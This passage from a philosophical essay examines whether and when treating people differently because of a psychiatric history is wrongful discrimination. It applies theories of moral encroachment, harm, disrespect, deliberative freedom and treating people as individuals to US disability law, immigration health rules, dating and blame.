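Both philosophers write mainly about race, but if moral encroachment is right about race, it should cover psychiatric diagnoses too. Bolinger includes a case in which 500 people watch an event and only 25 of them have paid. It is 95 per cent likely that Alfred, a spectator, got in without paying, but it would be wrong to fine him on that evidence alone. Being in a crowd is very different from belonging to a race, and Bolinger concludes that the core problem isn't the type of trait. She adds that generalisations about social groups expose the same people to the same mistakes again and again. That is plausibly true of people with a known psychiatric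 history, who may face the same assumption from an employer and then from a landlord.

The philosopher Georgi Gardiner rejects moral encroachment. *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner* (2020), an episode of the podcast Journal Entries, summarises her argument that people should simply follow the evidence, and that if they do, they will find that racist beliefs lack support or rest on errors in statistical reasoning. Many beliefs about mental illness fail in the same way. The manager who goes from "some studies found more crashes among drivers who are currently ill" to "Ana is dangerous" has made an ordinary mistake, which can be explained without a new theory of justification. It is harder to fault Agnes on Gardiner's approach, because her 91 per cent is correct, although she might still be at fault for treating 91 as if it were 100.

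Moral encroachment has two limits that matter more for Ana than for the man at the club. First, high stakes raise the standard of evidence for believing that she is safe as well as for believing that she is not. Passengers could die if the railway wrongly believes that she is safe, so the sensible course is to suspend judgement and find out more. Second, selectors can act without believing anything about the person they are judging. An insurer can charge Ana more because of a small chance that she will relapse, while fully expecting her to stay well. A theory about when one may believe that she will fall ill doesn't forbid this. A separate objection would be that the insurer fails to treat her as an individual, which Liu and Liang (2021), in *What it means to respect individuality*, consider a fault in judging people by pure statistics.

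### Direct threat and accommodation in American law

The Americans with Disabilities Act gives the relevance view legal force and adds to it. The Act protects people with a record of a seriously limiting condition as well as those who have one now, so it could cover Ana even though she is well. An employer may not use a standard that screens out disabled people unless the standard is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A requirement of "no history of psychiatric treatment" would be hard to defend for most jobs.

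For dangerous work, employers can also argue that someone poses a "direct threat", which the regulations define as a significant risk of substantial harm that reasonable accommodation can't eliminate or reduce. The employer must assess the particular person's present ability to do the job safely, using current medical knowledge or the best available objective evidence. The employer must also consider how long the risk would last, how serious and how likely the harm is, and how soon it might happen.

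A railway therefore could not reject Ana solely because of the average for former psychiatric patients. It would have to assess her individually. But Schauer's argument about pilots applies here too, because a doctor who assesses Ana will also rely on what usually happens to people like her, such as those who had one episode and then stayed well for six years. An individual assessment still relies on a group, though a narrower one that fits her better.

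The regulations also let employers cite a danger to the worker's own health. Chevron relied on this when it refused to have Mario Echazabal at its refinery, because its doctors thought the conditions there would damage his liver. Two medical witnesses disagreed. According to the account that FindLaw reproduces, the trial court ruled for Chevron because the company had reasonably relied on its doctors, whether or not they were right. An appeals court reversed the ruling because the act itself mentions only threats to others, but in 2002 the Supreme Court upheld the regulation.

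This view could easily hurt people with a history of mental illness. An employer might say it is rejecting Ana for her own good, because the stress of the job could make her ill again. But if she can do the work safely, the risk to her health mainly affects her, and she has as good a claim as anyone to decide whether the job is worth that risk.

The duty of accommodation goes further than the relevance view on its own. If a disabled person could do the job with a reasonable change, the employer has to make that change unless it would cause undue hardship. The editor's note to Chai Feldblum's *Employment Protections* (1991) describes this as a shift from asking disabled people what they can't do to asking what they can do and providing the support they need. For example, Ana's doctor might say that she could drive safely on regular day shifts, but rotating night shifts would disturb her sleep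 and make a relapse more likely. Her history would then be relevant to the job as the railway now runs it, but the railway would have to consider changing the rota before rejecting her.

An employer who turns Ana down because day shifts are awkward to arrange may have nothing against her. The inconvenience is real, and on a simple version of the relevance view it would be a good reason to reject her. Disability law requires him to accept some of that inconvenience, as does MacKay's second condition, which rules out discrimination when a less discriminatory method would not impose an undue burden.

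An employer hiring a train driver can usually treat people of different races fairly by ignoring race, because it doesn't affect how well someone can drive a train. In 2023 the Supreme Court went further and barred Harvard and the University of North Carolina from giving applicants credit for their race as such, although universities may still consider what an applicant writes about how race affected her life. With disability, however, fairness may require an employer to notice the difference and do something about it. If he holds every interview up a flight of stairs, he treats all applicants identically, but someone who uses a wheelchair can't get to the interview.

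### Health requirements for immigrants

Some countries reject immigrants because their health care would cost too much. Canada's law excludes applicants who might cause "excessive demand" on health or social services, but exempts refugees and the spouses and children of sponsors. As MacKay recounts, officials used to count a demand as excessive if the expected cost was above the Canadian average, then $6,655 a year. On that basis they refused people with conditions such as Down syndrome, autism and deafness. In June 2018 the government tripled the threshold. Even before then, few applicants were refused under the rule. In 2015 Canada refused 473 people under it and granted permanent residency to 271,847.

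Few of these people chose their condition. MacKay thinks this doesn't settle whether Canada may turn them away, just as it doesn't settle the case of the blind truck driver. He also thinks a state needs more reason to turn someone away than that the person would cost money, because saving money matters only when it helps pay for things such as health care and schools. The cost must be large enough to interfere with one of those purposes, even after officials subtract the taxes that the applicant and her family would pay. Someone who needs $8,000 of care a year when the average is $6,655 would hardly make a difference. MacKay concludes that a narrow version of the rule could be permissible, but that the existing rules in many countries are probably too broad.

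A rule about the next five years' costs probably wouldn't exclude Ana unless her illness were likely to return, but it might exclude someone who needs constant psychiatric care. MacKay adds a condition that could protect some of these people. He imagines a deaf applicant who would need expensive help only because Canada had failed in its duty to include deaf people, for instance by not teaching everyone sign language. Canada would then have to fix that failure instead of rejecting her for the cost. Likewise, an applicant with schizophrenia might look expensive only because a country spends heavily on hospital beds and offers patients too little help to stay out of hospital.

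## The view that the wrong lies in harm, disrespect or lower standing

If the railway won't let Dora sell tickets because some travellers dislike her birthmark, many people will think it has wronged her, even if hiring her would lose it business. Several philosophers would explain the wrong by what the refusal does to Dora or what it conveys about her. Their theories mostly don't depend on how someone came to have a trait. That should help Ana, since nobody would need to find out whether she stopped taking her medication.

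### Harm to people who are already badly off

The simplest explanation is that discrimination hurts people. In *Private Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2006) argues that discrimination is bad because of its consequences, and that a given loss is worse when the person who suffers it is worse off. Missing out on a job matters more to someone who has been unemployed for three years than to someone with two other offers. He also takes account of what people deserve, which might make a few questions about Ana's past relevant again.

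Applying this theory requires knowing how people with a given trait are doing. Gosselin (2024), in *Mental Illness Stigma and Devaluation of the Relational Self*, reports that many people with mental illness are homeless or out of work. Many landlords won't rent to people they know to be mentally ill. Employers are less willing to interview or hire them, and more likely to withdraw an offer when they find out. A railway that rejects former patients without good reason therefore tends to add to their existing losses. The same goes for rejecting black applicants in a country where other employers and landlords also turn them away. Ben's rejection will usually do less damage, because most employers don't care how tall he is.

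These are only tendencies. If Ana has savings and a supportive family, losing the job may hurt her less than it would hurt a short man with neither. Harm to passengers counts too, so the railway may still reject anyone who would drive dangerously.

Much of the harm also comes from many small acts combined. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is a problem for the theory, because a single employer may make no difference to the overall pattern. Lippert-Rasmussen (2020), in *Moreau on Discrimination*, raises a similar worry about Sophia Moreau's view. Taking a flight to a workshop in Toronto contributes to global warming, but so little that it may not be wrong. An employer could say the same about his part in excluding psychiatric patients, but his excuse is weaker because he has also deprived Ana of a job.

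A harder case is discrimination that leaves the victim no worse off. Suppose the manager despises former psychiatric patients and rejects Ana for that reason. He tells her that another applicant had more experience, and she believes him. A week later she gets a better-paid job driving trams, and nobody ever learns his real reason. Ana ends up better off, but he still seems to have wronged her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several replies to a case like this one. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that the manager may have shown bad character without doing anything impermissible. Someone else might say that Ana was harmed by the loss of this particular job. But then all discrimination in the neutral sense would be wrong to some degree, including the railway's rejection of Carl for speeding. Richard Arneson suggests that a rule against discrimination may do more good if everyone follows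 it, even in harmless cases, than if each person decides when discrimination is harmless.

Arneson's reply seems the best of these, since a manager who despises psychiatric patients is a poor judge of how his decisions affect them. But it doesn't quite fit Ana's complaint, because if she found out, she would presumably be angry about how he regarded her, not about his breaking a useful rule.

### Why mental illness is closer to race than to eye colour

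Lippert-Rasmussen limits the word "discrimination" to treatment explained by people's membership of different socially salient groups, meaning groups that matter in many areas of life. Race and sex are salient in this sense, but having green eyes isn't. A green-eyed applicant who meets an employer who dislikes green eyes can try the next employer. She will probably conclude that the first one was odd, and is unlikely to think less of herself.

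A trait can be salient even if others can't see it. Lippert-Rasmussen gives the example of gay people in a homophobic society, who often hide their sexuality but face very different treatment if others find out. Ana is in much the same position. Her hospital stay may greatly affect a conversation with a stranger, but only if the stranger knows about it.

He includes disabled people among the salient groups. People with a psychiatric history also seem to qualify, and have for a long time. In 1882 the US Congress barred any "lunatic" from immigrating. European and American authorities confined large numbers of people in asylums during the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, many for years and against their will. American public mental hospitals still held more than half a million patients in the mid-1950s. Many American states also passed laws that let institutions sterilise patients without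 their consent. The zoning rule in Cleburne was part of the same history. People with green eyes have no comparable history of being institutionalised for that trait.

The comparison with race is imperfect, because some of those patients were too ill to look after themselves. But the asylums probably encouraged the public to think that psychiatric patients belong somewhere else. Landlords who refuse former patients today act as if they still believe this.

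Salience also comes in degrees. Lippert-Rasmussen distinguishes how much a trait matters in a given setting from how many settings it matters in. Height probably falls between eye colour and race, because it affects sport, dating and a few jobs but seldom whether someone can rent a flat. Psychiatric histories vary in salience too, since a few months of mild depression ten years ago will put off fewer people than a diagnosis of schizophrenia.

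In Lippert-Rasmussen's view, salience doesn't matter morally in itself. He imagines someone who discriminates against anyone with even a distant ancestor from Inverness. If this did as much harm as racial discrimination and came from as much hatred, it would be just as bad, even though having such an ancestor isn't a salient trait. Salience is useful mainly as a sign that the harm is likely to be large. So the history of asylums helps explain why many people may reject Ana for the same reason, but it doesn't by itself make rejecting her wrong.

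### Giving someone's interests too little weight

In the harmless case, the trouble seems to lie in the manager's attitude. Larry Alexander originally argued that discrimination is disrespectful when it comes from a false belief that some people have less moral worth than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Lippert-Rasmussen's counterexample, in which animals have the same moral status as humans. One scientist does painful experiments on them because he wrongly thinks they count for less. Another does the same experiments even though he knows they count equally. The second scientist is hardly more respectful than the first, though he has no false belief about the animals' worth.

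Benjamin Eidelson looks instead at how people reach their decisions. On his account, respecting someone as an equal means trying to find out what their interests are and giving these as much weight as other people's unless there is good reason not to. Both scientists fail to do this. The second also defies a truth he accepts, and Eidelson thinks this contempt makes his conduct worse.

Suppose two managers reject Ana. One throws her form away when he reaches the word "hospital", without considering what the job would mean to her. The other considers what she stands to lose, sends her to a specialist, and rejects her only after the specialist reports a high risk of relapse. On Eidelson's account, only the first manager disrespects her. A manager who throws away every form from a black applicant shows the same kind of disrespect, and a manager who rejects Ben without asking whether anyone could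 adjust the seat might too.

This means that Eidelson's theory doesn't separate mental illness from eye colour in principle. An employer who didn't care what happened to green-eyed people would disrespect them too. The difference is that people are far more likely to discount the interests of someone they think of as mad. (Eidelson has a further account of what it takes to treat people as individuals, which concerns their choices.)

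A common objection is that people's reasons for an act don't affect whether it is permissible. Someone who saves a drowning swimmer in the hope of a reward acts permissibly, but for a poor reason. T. M. Scanlon, who is well known for this argument, makes an exception for discrimination. The exception is plausible where employers have a free choice. They may dismiss someone for many reasons, but dislike of women doesn't seem to be one of them.

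The exception looks less plausible when the employer has no choice. Suppose the specialist finds that Ana would be a serious danger to passengers, and the manager who has to reject her is delighted because he despises psychiatric patients. The manager deserves criticism, but the railway still shouldn't hire her.

### Demeaning people

In *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect*, Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong because it demeans people, not because of what a manager thinks or what consequences follow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that whether an action demeans someone depends on its social meaning, which comes partly from how people have treated the group before. Firing a woman for being a woman is demeaning because employers have long used sex to treat women as inferior. Firing her for the number of syllables in her surname would be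 bizarre, but it wouldn't have that meaning.

A job advertisement with the words "no former psychiatric patients" would be demeaning on this view, much like one that excluded black applicants. Readers would connect it with familiar stereotypes of people with mental illness, which Gosselin says include being incompetent, irrational, dangerous and incurable. A notice that drivers must be tall enough to reach the controls doesn't insult short people in the same way. The railway doesn't demean Ana by sending her to a doctor if it sends every applicant, but it might if it sent only her and gave no reason.

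Hellman's view is less helpful with rules that have bad effects but no insulting message. A minimum height excludes more women than men, even if whoever wrote it was thinking only of the cab. Lippert-Rasmussen discusses a similar case in which an employer hires for physical strength because the job involves heavy machinery, and so takes on few women. He thinks the employer may be discriminating indirectly, perhaps without being to blame, if engineers could have designed the machines for both sexes and male dominance explains why they didn't. Hellman thinks the law may ban such rules for other reasons, but she doesn't consider the rules wrong in the way that demeaning people is wrong.

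She also holds that only someone with power over another person can demean them. Moreau objects that a male student can demean a female classmate by keeping her out of a study group because of her sex, although neither has power over the other. This objection is fair, and it matters for Ana because her neighbours and friends have no authority over her.

Eidelson raises a deeper problem with social meaning. A tourist who doesn't know the local language well uses a word that turns out to be a slur. If nobody is hurt, and the tourist couldn't have been expected to know better, it is hard to see what he has done wrong. If somebody is hurt, or he should have known, then the harm or the carelessness explains the wrong. In either case, the word's meaning alone doesn't seem to make his act wrong.

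Defenders of Hellman's approach can reply that the meaning of an act is the attitude that observers could reasonably attribute to the person who did it, given the context. Nobody who understood the tourist's situation would attribute contempt to him, but an employer who advertises for "no former psychiatric patients" in his own country has no such excuse. Andrea Sangiovanni adds that a demeaning act can damage someone's ability to value herself in her dealings with others, and that it does so because of what it means. His view is therefore partly a theory of harm, but one can't describe that harm without mentioning the act's message.

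### The freedom not to think about a diagnosis

Moreau thinks that discrimination wrongs people by treating them as inferior, and that it can do this in at least three ways. The first is social subordination, in which a whole group has less power than others and people take its members less seriously. The second is denying someone a basic good, meaning something a person needs to be, and be seen as, a full member of society. The third is denying someone deliberative freedom.

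The first two apply fairly easily to mental illness. Gosselin argues that people dismiss what the mentally ill say because they assume the speakers are incompetent or dangerous. Subordination can also happen without anyone intending it. Moreau's example is the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, which for years required officers to wear a Stetson at formal ceremonies. Sikhs couldn't wear one over a turban, so they couldn't join. Similarly, a rota of changing night shifts may suit most drivers but make Ana ill. One job with one railway probably isn't a basic good, but a home and some chance of work surely are. Ben is unlikely to lose either because of his height.

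Moreau (2020), in *The Relevance of Deliberative Freedom*, describes deliberative freedom as being able to think about how to live, and act on the answer, without having to count a personal trait as a drawback or keep it constantly in mind. One of her examples is the Indian sprinter Dutee Chand, whom athletics officials suspended because her natural testosterone was above their limit for women. Chand moved to another town, phoned her parents less often for fear of upsetting them, and hesitated to ask her friends to meet her. She had to consider what people were saying about her gender before making even small decisions.

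A psychiatric history can have this effect on someone nobody has rejected yet. Suppose Ana tells no one about the hospital. She likes a new colleague, but he used to live near the ward, so she keeps her distance in case he remembers her. She doesn't apply for a better job because the form asks about past illnesses. When friends talk about what they were doing six years ago, she has a story ready, but she must remember which version she told to whom. If she sleeps badly for a week, she tries not to look tired. Before each new friendship or job, she has to work out how likely people are to discover her past and what she would lose if they did.

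Everyone can see Dora's birthmark, so she needn't worry about being found out, but she can't forget about it in public. Many black Americans can't forget about their race in public either. As Moreau points out, an employer may take a black applicant's lateness as proof of laziness but assume that a white applicant got stuck in traffic. If people knew about Ana's illness, they might similarly blame her bad moods on it. Ben has to consider his height when he applies to drive trains, but probably not when he chooses his friends.

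Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that every such burden restricts deliberation. If women earned 10 per cent less than men in every occupation, that would be unjust, but a woman choosing between law and the army could ignore it, because it wouldn't change which of them pays better. Moreau (2020), in *Discrimination Subordination And Deliberative Freedom*, replies that the woman can't forget her sex precisely because it disadvantages her whatever she does. Ana's case doesn't depend on who is right, because her risk of exposure varies from job to job and friend to friend, and so changes what she should choose.

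But nobody has a right to complete deliberative freedom. Someone who wants to play professional hockey in Canada faces fierce competition because the sport is popular there, and that wrongs nobody. According to Moreau, people have a right to a particular deliberative freedom when denying it would fail to respect them as equally capable of running their own lives. Whether someone has this right depends on whether the burden comes from her own choices or from other people's assumptions about her, how much of her life it affects, and what is at stake for everyone else.

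By these standards, Ana has a strong claim to rent a flat without worrying about her medical past, since a landlord has little reason to care about it. She has a much weaker claim to drive trains without being asked about it, because passengers have a great deal at stake and a proper medical assessment would replace other people's assumptions with evidence.

### Whether Moreau's three wrongs are really one

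Hellman (2020), in *Moreau's Pluralism about Discrimination*, suspects that subordination, or the demeaning of people, accounts for most of what Moreau's theory explains. Moreau's main example of a missing basic good is clean drinking water in remote indigenous communities in Canada. Hellman asks why this is also discrimination, since everyone has a right to water. She answers that in Canada the failure to provide it carries an insulting message about indigenous people, partly because of old stereotypes associating them with dirt.

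Hellman makes a similar point about deliberative freedom. Moreau thinks that a Muslim employee may have a right not to have to choose between her job and praying during the working day, but has no right to other people's money for a pilgrimage. Hellman can't see how Moreau's test separates the two, since both burdens come from the employee's religion. She also notes that Moreau ties deliberative freedom to equality by saying that our societies happen to value autonomy. In a society that prized taking orders from the government, it would be insulting not to be given orders. So the wrong may depend on whether a society regards the treatment as a mark of lower status.

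Moreau accepts that all the wrongs she describes involve treating people as inferior in a broad sense, but denies that they are all only a matter of a group's low standing. People who complain about them want different remedies. A community without clean water wants water, and would still need it even if the insulting message disappeared. She adds that many rules, like the one about the Stetson, send no demeaning message.

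In *Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination*, Sangiovanni also denies that deliberative freedom provides a separate ground for objecting to discrimination. He thinks the loss of that freedom is a symptom of the wrong, which is always social subordination. Moreau (2024) replies in *Equality, Subordination, and Methodology in Discrimination Theory* with the example of well-off elderly and disabled people in the countryside who lose their bus service. They aren't subordinate in the rest of their lives, but they have lost something they need to take part in society. She warns against assuming that disabled people as a group are always subordinate. She also admits that she is less sure than she was about why deliberative freedom matters to discrimination.

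The example of Ana's secret suggests that each side is partly right. If nobody looked down on former psychiatric patients, she would have little to hide, so the group's low standing explains why she loses her freedom. But Ana may be well paid and popular, and nobody who knows her treats her as inferior. She has still lost the ability to make friends and change jobs without having to consider her secret. An application form that doesn't ask about past illnesses unless they matter to the job would help her long before public attitudes improve.

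### Dating and friendship

Most people think that an employer may not reject someone for her race, but that whom they date is their own business. Lippert-Rasmussen finds this puzzling. He counts lovers and friends among those who can discriminate, and sees no intrinsic moral difference between their choices and those of a state. One person's refusal may do little harm, but thousands of similar refusals can do as much harm as a discriminatory law. Degn and Midtgaard also challenge the usual distinction in *Do we have a duty not to discriminate when we date?*, where they reject several arguments for a right to discriminate in romantic life, including one from freedom of association.

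Philosophers writing about this have paid particular attention to race and looks. Midtgaard, in *‘I’m Just Stating a Preference!’ Lookism in Online Dating Profiles*, argues that it can be wrong to rule people out solely because of their looks. Someone who does this may be disrespectfully unwilling to see past a feature to the person, and may also help sustain serious inequalities that nobody chose. Both points apply to the man who lost interest when Ana mentioned the hospital. If most men react as he did, many people with a psychiatric history will end up alone. Gosselin argues that such shunning also deprives them of practical help and a sense of belonging.

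A serious mental illness differs from race, though, because it can greatly affect a couple's life. A man who refuses to date black women can't point to anything about their race that would affect living with them, apart from other people's prejudice. If Ana relapsed, her partner would probably do much of the caring. He might reasonably want to know how likely that is, but this is a reason to ask her about it, not to stop listening when she mentions the hospital.

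A second man does ask. He learns that Ana has been well for six years, and he likes her. But he grew up looking after a mother with severe depression, and after a week's thought he decides he can't risk doing that again. The outcome for Ana is the same as with the first man, but on Eidelson's account only the second man has taken her interests seriously. His decision also implies less about psychiatric patients in general, because it has so much to do with his own childhood.

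Even the first man doesn't owe Ana a date. *Dilemmas of dating* (2024) accepts that there are reasons not to reject people for their appearance alone, but says that dating someone out of duty may be neither feasible nor respectful. Ana probably wouldn't want a man to take her to dinner just to fight stigma. In Moreau's terms, the first man's interest in choosing his own partner is so strong that Ana can have no right to be that partner, however much his refusal adds to her burden.

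A more modest duty is easier to defend. In *The Deliberative Duty and Other Individual Antidiscrimination Duties in the Dating Sphere*, Degn (2023) proposes a deliberative duty, which would presumably govern how people think about possible partners but leave the final choice to them. For the first man, it might mean asking himself what exactly he is afraid of and whether he has any reason to think it is true of Ana. He may find some support for his reluctance about a diagnosis, but he should find none if he asks the same questions about race.

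Friends have less excuse than lovers for dropping Ana. A friend doesn't usually share a home, money or children with her, and can remain a friend without becoming her carer. Someone who has known her for three years also has far better evidence of what she is like than a month in hospital could give him. If he stops calling when he hears about her hospital stay, the most likely explanations are fear and embarrassment, and in that case he is acting much more like someone who drops a friend on learning her race.

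## The view that people should be judged by their choices and motives

Carl drove too fast three times, so the railway knows something about how he behaves. It learns nothing comparable from Dora's birthmark or Ana's past illness. Many people conclude that judgements of character, at least, should rest on what people choose to do and why.

On this view, people should be judged by what their actions show about them. It is easy to confuse with the control view, on which what matters is whether a person could help having a trait. The religious convert has control over her faith, but converting shows no ill will towards anyone, so nobody has reason to think worse of her. A man who never chose his violent temper may still deserve blame if he hits someone out of spite.

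### Three ways to treat someone as an individual

People who want to be judged by their choices and motives often say "treat me as an individual", but philosophers disagree about what that means. In *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, Munch and Knudsen test the rival answers on the case of a college applicant called Muhammad. Parker, the head of admissions, infers from Muhammad's name that he belongs to a racial group with a higher crime rate. Parker throws the application away to avoid the risk of admitting a criminal. Most people would say that Parker wrongs Muhammad, but they might explain why in different ways.

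According to Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, you treat someone as an individual if and only if you use all the relevant information you can reasonably get, including statistics. Parker fails this test because he had Muhammad's CV in his hand and hardly looked at it. A manager who knew only about Ana's hospital stay, and had no way of finding out more, could rely on averages and still treat her as an individual.

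Benjamin Eidelson objects that this turns a complaint about how one person relates to another into general advice to be careful with evidence, and Munch and Knudsen agree. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, makes a similar point with the example of a woman who misjudges a cup in her cupboard because she ignored what she could easily have found out. She has failed to treat the cup as an individual in Lippert-Rasmussen's sense, but she hasn't wronged it, so we still need to explain why people are owed more than cups.

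Eidelson, in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, thinks the explanation is autonomy, meaning people's ability to reflect, choose and so partly shape their own lives. He compares someone who ignores this to a critic who judges a work of art but disregards everything the artist did to the raw material. His account requires anyone judging a person to give reasonable weight to evidence of the choices by which she has shaped her life, if that evidence is relevant and reasonably available. It also requires anyone predicting her choices to allow that she could choose differently. *Treating People as Individuals* (Eidelson 2013) explains that this doesn't rule out generalising. Parker could have considered statistics as well as the CV, but he relied on a crude statistic and ignored everything Muhammad had done.

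Eidelson distinguishes this kind of respect from deciding case by case, which we can do even with dogs if we test each animal instead of banning a breed. One of his examples of the case-by-case idea is *New York City Transit Authority v. Beazer* (1979), in which the U.S. Supreme Court let the authority refuse to employ anyone taking methadone, a treatment for heroin addiction, but remarked that a general rule was probably unwise. Eidelson's account suggests a stronger objection. Someone who starts methadone treatment and keeps to it has usually made an important choice about her life, and the rule treats that choice as a reason to reject her. An employer who counts years of psychiatric treatment against an applicant makes the same mistake.

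Munch and Knudsen replace autonomy with agency, the simpler ability to act on one's own beliefs, desires and intentions. They think a judgement about how someone will act should rest on evidence that bears on that person's agency. In one of their examples, a father in an emergency room grabs the first person he sees in a white coat. His stereotype is sensible because being a doctor explains both why people wear white coats there and why they help sick children. No such explanation links Muhammad's race to a future crime.

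They also describe Mohsen, whose long addiction to opioids has cost him his autonomy. When he applies for a job at a grocery store, the manager, Patricia, rejects him because she has often seen him behave erratically. She seems to treat him as an individual, since she is responding to his own behavior. If she had rejected him for his race, he would have had a complaint, even though he has no autonomy for her to disrespect. This matters for people having a psychotic episode, who may have little autonomy and are especially likely to encounter stereotypes. Eidelson could reply that few people lose their autonomy completely, much as he has said about children.

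Suppose Ana has driven buses for the past four years, and the railway has a good reference from the bus company and a letter from a specialist who thinks she is unlikely to fall ill again. The manager sees the word "hospital" and considers nothing else. Lippert-Rasmussen would fault him for ignoring both documents. Eidelson would care more about the reference, because it records what Ana has done with her life, whereas a good prognosis may be largely luck. Munch and Knudsen would ask why the manager never considered whether the old illness still affects how she acts. All of them would condemn him, so the railway can treat Ana properly without deciding which theory is right.

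Beeghly doubts that any version of the demand to treat people as individuals can identify all wrongful stereotyping. The demand can't forbid every judgement based on group membership, since a lost five-year-old does nothing wrong when she asks someone in a shop uniform for help. Lippert-Rasmussen and Eidelson avoid that result by requiring people to use only the information that is reasonably available to them, but Beeghly argues that their accounts then excuse too much. She imagines a man on a bus who passes a gay rights protest and silently calls the protesters degenerate paedophiles. He grew up in a closed sect and can't get off the bus to talk to them, so better information isn't reasonably available to him. He also accepts that they make their own choices. On both accounts he may count as treating them as individuals, which Beeghly finds impossible to believe.

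The same could be true of a passenger who sees people outside a psychiatric clinic and thinks "maniacs". Beeghly concludes that the demand applies to only some wrongful stereotyping, and that its force always depends on other moral objections, such as disrespect. She is probably right, but this does little to help the railway's case, because the railway, unlike the man on the bus, has Ana's reference on file and can phone her doctor if she agrees.

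### What an illness can do that a birthmark can't

If people should be judged by their actions, the causes of those actions matter. Dora's birthmark doesn't affect her motives, except through how she feels about people who stare. Mental illness can affect motives directly. A man may move house because of a delusion that his neighbour is spying on him, and a woman with severe depression may stop answering her friends' messages. Her friends can't tell from the silence alone whether she is ill or has lost interest in them.

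They may mistake a symptom for a fault, but they may also start treating everything she does as a symptom. P. F. Strawson's work helps explain what is wrong with that. As Murphy and Washington (2022) explain in *Agency in Mental Illness and Cognitive Disability*, he thought two kinds of reason lead us to stop blaming people. An excuse, such as "He didn't know" or "They left him no alternative", concerns a particular act, and we go on expecting goodwill from the person. An exemption concerns the person, who seems to lack the capacities that blame presupposes. Strawson's examples include "He's only a child" and "He's a hopeless schizophrenic". We may then take what he called an "objective" attitude, thinking about how to manage or control the person instead of resenting him.

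Exempting someone from blame can be insulting, even though it sounds kind. Suppose Ana complains to a friend that he forgot to meet her at the station, and he gently asks whether she is still taking her tablets. He is treating her complaint as a symptom, which lets him avoid answering it. Another day she lets him down and apologises, and he tells her that there is nothing to forgive because she can't help it. She can't make amends to someone who doesn't believe she is capable of doing wrong. He would be unlikely to treat Dora this way.

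Murphy and Washington think it is far worse to overlook someone's agency than to treat someone as having agency he lacks. That seems right between friends, but it is less clear in a criminal court, where treating a deluded defendant as having full agency could send him to prison for decades.

Most illnesses call for something less sweeping than an exemption. Murphy and Washington point out that a disorder may impair someone only partly, for a few weeks, or in one area of life. They discuss an example from the philosophers Benjamin Kozuch and Michael McKenna, in which Jane is overwhelmed by anxiety and says something cruel to a co-worker. If she couldn't help it, she has an excuse, but she should still apologise once she has calmed down. A co-worker who accepts the apology excuses the remark without treating Jane as a patient.

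### Forgetting, misunderstanding and not caring

Arpaly, in *Quality of Will and (Some) Unusual Behavior*, judges people with mental disorders by the same test as everyone else. On her view, a wrong act deserves blame only if it comes from ill will or moral indifference. Moral indifference means not caring enough about the things a moral person cares about, such as whether other people suffer.

Her opening example, which doesn't involve a disorder, is about a historian, Ophelia, who emails her colleague Amina to ask about an article. Amina decides to wait until she remembers the title, and then forgets about the email. Ophelia says Amina would have remembered if someone famous had asked. Gail, the department's administrator, replies that Amina also forgets emails from famous people and emails about her own tenure case, and even loses her cheques. Ophelia and Gail are arguing about whether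 Amina cared. Most people look after their own interests, so if Amina forgets things that affect hers, the likely explanation is a bad memory.

Cognitive impairment can excuse people for similar reasons. Someone who can't grasp the idea of property can't be indifferent to it, just as Arpaly's cats aren't showing her disrespect when they damage her computer. Less severe impairments can excuse by causing ignorance, as when a man with dementia mistakes poison for sugar and puts it in a guest's coffee. But impairment doesn't excuse everything. An autistic man who hurts a friend because he doesn't notice how she feels deserves no blame, but he may deserve it if he hurts her on purpose.

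Irrationality is more complicated. Arpaly borrows the philosopher David Pears's distinction between "hot" irrationality, which comes from an emotion or desire, and "cold" irrationality, which does not. If schizophrenia makes a man certain that a stranger is the devil, and he attacks the stranger to protect the world, his irrationality is cold, and he shows neither ill will nor indifference. Another man believes an absurd conspiracy theory about Jews because he hates them. His belief is a symptom of his hatred, so it can hardly excuse him. Arpaly adds that the two kinds can combine, for instance if neurological factors determine whether a hateful man becomes an ordinary conspiracy theorist or a psychotic one. It is then hard to judge by her test how much blame he deserves.

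Depression is a harder test for Arpaly's view, because it can look exactly like not caring. Some depressed people have false beliefs that explain their behaviour. A woman might miss a meeting because she is convinced that her presence would only do harm. But Arpaly also imagines Seth, whose beliefs are all reasonable. He misses a meeting he ought to attend because he has almost no motivation to do anything, so Arpaly has to explain why he isn't simply lazy.

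Arpaly answers that people can expect something in their gut without believing it. Fatma is too frightened to step onto a glass bridge, but she cheerfully lets her children run across it, so she can't really believe it will break. Arpaly suggests that Seth has a similar gut feeling that nothing he does will help him or anyone else. Unlike a lazy man who skips the meeting because he would rather watch television, Seth feels defeated before he starts, which gives him at least a partial excuse.

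This hypothesis about what depression is like is plausible, but Arpaly's verdict depends on it. If Seth had truly stopped caring about his colleagues, her theory would seem to count that against him however ill he was. Arpaly doubts that depressed people are usually like that. Gail's test helps somewhat, since people with depression often also miss meetings that matter to themselves. But the test assumes that people care about their own interests. Arpaly admits that not everyone does, and someone with severe depression may well not.

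Arpaly's approach also explains why she objects to the claim, which many psychiatrists make to patients, that any mental disorder is a disease "just like diabetes". In *How it is not "just like diabetes"*, Arpaly (2005) calls this misleading because it suggests that disorders are radically different from other states of mind, including in how we should morally assess them. In later work, she points out that practical considerations affect what psychiatrists count as a disorder. For example, a psychiatrist might diagnose a grieving man with depression so that his insurance will pay for help. That may be a good reason for the diagnosis, but it has no bearing on whether the man is to blame for shouting at his sister.

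The slogan may still comfort patients who think they brought their illness on themselves. But diabetes isn't always as simple as the slogan implies. Low blood sugar can make a man with diabetes confused and irritable, and a colleague he snaps at would have to ask the same question about him as about Jane. Any bodily condition that affects how someone thinks and feels raises this problem, but Dora's birthmark does not.

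### From the diagnosis to the act

King and May argue that a diagnosis alone can't settle whether someone is responsible. In their example, a man with narcolepsy who drops a priceless vase because he suddenly loses muscle strength has a complete excuse, but if a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder drops it, his diagnosis will usually be irrelevant. A disorder excuses an act only if its symptoms significantly impair an ability that responsibility requires, and do so in that very act.

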